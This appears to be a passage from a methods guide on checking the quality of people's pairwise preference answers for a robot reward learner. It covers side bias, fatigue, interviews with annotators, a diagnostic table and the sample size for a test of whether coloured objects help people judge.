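### Sides, speed and tiredness

If the system assigns the sides at random, the left and right buttons should receive about the same number of answers. In 100 clear choices, 40 to 60 on the left is normal, while 70 would be a strong sign that the person habitually favors that side. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that people comparing images chose the one labelled A between 53% and 70% of the time, depending on the person.

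Swapped repeats are a more direct test. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) showed people 15 pairs and the same 15 in reverse order, then counted the pairs on which the order seemed to have decided the answer. Random errors also produce such cases, so the count should be compared with the number expected from errors alone. An owner with no side habit and a 10% error rate would press the same side both times on 2.7 of 15 pairs on average. Those errors would fall about equally on the left and right, while a habit would favor one side. If nine swapped pairs got the same side twice, and eight of those were on the left, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since it would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

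The effect of position may well be small. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) measured a 5.1% difference by position in people's comparisons of text, and the annotators' habits are only one possible explanation. Besides randomising the sides, the builder can have the learner correct for the effect. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) did this with a model that produced more accurate rankings from crowd answers than earlier models. The simplest correction adds a constant to the left table's reward advantage. A constant of 0.2 means that people choose the left of two equally good tables 55% of the time.

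Speed is harder to interpret because people get faster with practice, as participants in the study by Lyu and colleagues did. A falling response time is a problem only if the answers also get worse. The builder can check this by comparing repeats from the second and third blocks, pooled over several people.

Long runs of the same answer are another sign of tiredness. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, though the trend was weak for one of them. Runs of five or more became common in the same batches in which agreement fell most steeply. Several texts in a row on the same subject can really have the same sentiment, but when table pairs are shown in random order with random sides, their content should not lengthen the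 runs. If an owner answers left 40% of the time, right 40% and "equal" 20%, the average run should be about 1.6. An average of 2.5 in the last block would suggest that the owner had stopped looking.

*Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) found that people labelling conversations began to show signs of fatigue after an hour. Turning 3D scenes may tire people sooner, so a break every 40 pairs seems worth the little time it takes.

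### Asking people what they were judging

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating a question can't reveal whether annotators interpret it differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be perfectly consistent. The researchers recommend interviews, among other methods, to find out how people understand the question.

They also found inconsistent answers among people who passed attention checks. One person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the person had no real opinion. An owner who has no opinion about where the fork lies may answer just as inconsistently, and the AI should then stop asking about forks.

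For the interview, the builder can pick two pairs the owner answered quickly, two that came out differently the second time, and one "equal" answer, then ask:

- What did you look at first?
- What made you choose this table?
- What did "better" mean to you here?
- Did you change your mind about what matters during the session?

The builder should ask these questions without naming any objects, because asking "Did you notice the mug?" encourages people to say yes. They can then compare the replies with what the owner wrote at the start.

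The written statements in Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' study show how much people can differ even when the question is narrow. Six of 12 participants gave the same general rule, that sharper utensils should stay further away from people. The other six described five variations. One wanted a personal safety zone that no utensil should enter, while others didn't care about the distance beyond a certain point. For the stove, seven shared a general rule and five had their own rules, including one who made an exception when the robot was holding a spatula.

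An owner's disagreement with other owners is not evidence of poor answers. Someone who thinks a spoon and a spatula are equally sharp will press "equal" on pairs where someone else picks a side, and neither is making a mistake. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* found that people who declared more ties agreed less with the group, and suggests that too many ties hide real differences in quality, but its conclusion may be true of image quality without applying to owners' answers.

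### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to test next |
|---|---|---|
| Many "equal" answers on pairs with large known differences | The view hides an object, or people overlook it | Check the view log, show the pair from another angle, then describe the difference in words |
| "Equal" answers only on nearly identical pairs | The learner picks pairs that are too similar | Mix in pairs with clearly visible differences |
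| One side gets far more answers | A habit, or sides that aren't random | Check the assignment of sides, then count left-left and right-right answers on swapped repeats |
| Answers speed up while consistency falls | Tiredness or boredom | Give a break, then repeat pairs from the first block |
| Answers speed up and consistency holds | Practice | Nothing |
| Check questions go well, but people switch tables on repeats | Weak preferences, or a standard that changed along the way | Sort the repeats by size of difference, and ask whether the standard changed |
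| People agree with themselves but not with each other | Real disagreement, or different readings of the question | Interview them; if they read it the same way, learn a separate reward function for each |
| Repeats agree, but the learner predicts new answers badly | The learner lacks something people can see, or its reward model is too simple | Ask for reasons, then add the missing information |

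If several symptoms appear together, the builder should first check whether the view hides something people need to see. A hidden mug can cause "equal" answers, switches and apparent disagreement, and checking for this takes a minute.

### Testing whether colour helps

A builder can run the missing comparison of coloured and plain objects with about 40 people. The pairs need correct answers, so the test should use questions about one feature or give everyone the same written rule, such as "A laptop over the edge is worst, then a full mug beside the laptop, then a plate out of the rack." Half the people see a blue mug and half see plain objects. If the same people saw both versions, those who had learned to look for the blue mug would probably look for the plain one too, which would hide part of the effect of colour.

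Suppose people answer 80% of the plain pairs correctly, and the builder wants to be able to detect a rise to 90%. A standard calculation, with an 80% chance of detecting the rise and a 5% risk of a false alarm, gives

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / 0.1² ≈ 196

so the test needs about 200 answers per condition. That assumes the answers are independent. Twenty answers from one careful person are more alike than 20 answers from 20 people, so they carry less information about people in general. The required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. With 20 answers each and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and the test needs about 390 answers per condition, or 20 people. If ρ is 0.1, it needs 29.

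Some pairs must have the cue on the wrong object, such as a blue mug standing safely on its tray while the plain laptop sticks out over the table's edge. Without these pairs, the test can't show whether colour misleads people. Suppose the blue colour raises accuracy from 80% to 95% on the four fifths of pairs where the mug decides the answer, and lowers it from 80% to 60% on the rest, where the laptop does. Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 88%, even though people now miss twice as many endangered laptops.

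The builder should therefore analyse these pairs separately. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% takes about 80 independent answers per condition, or about 95 if each person gives five. So each of the 40 people could judge 25 pairs, 20 in which the mug decides the answer and five in which the laptop does. Making the wrong cues more common would reduce the number of people needed, but participants might learn to ignore the colour.

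On pairs with a large known difference, "equal" counts as a wrong answer and "I can't tell" is counted separately. The builder should also record the time per pair, since colour may make people faster without making them more accurate.

With 100 answers per condition on the pairs where the laptop is in danger, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy between conditions is about 12 percentage points. Even if the test shows no drop in accuracy, the blue mug could still be causing people to get one more answer in ten wrong on these pairs.
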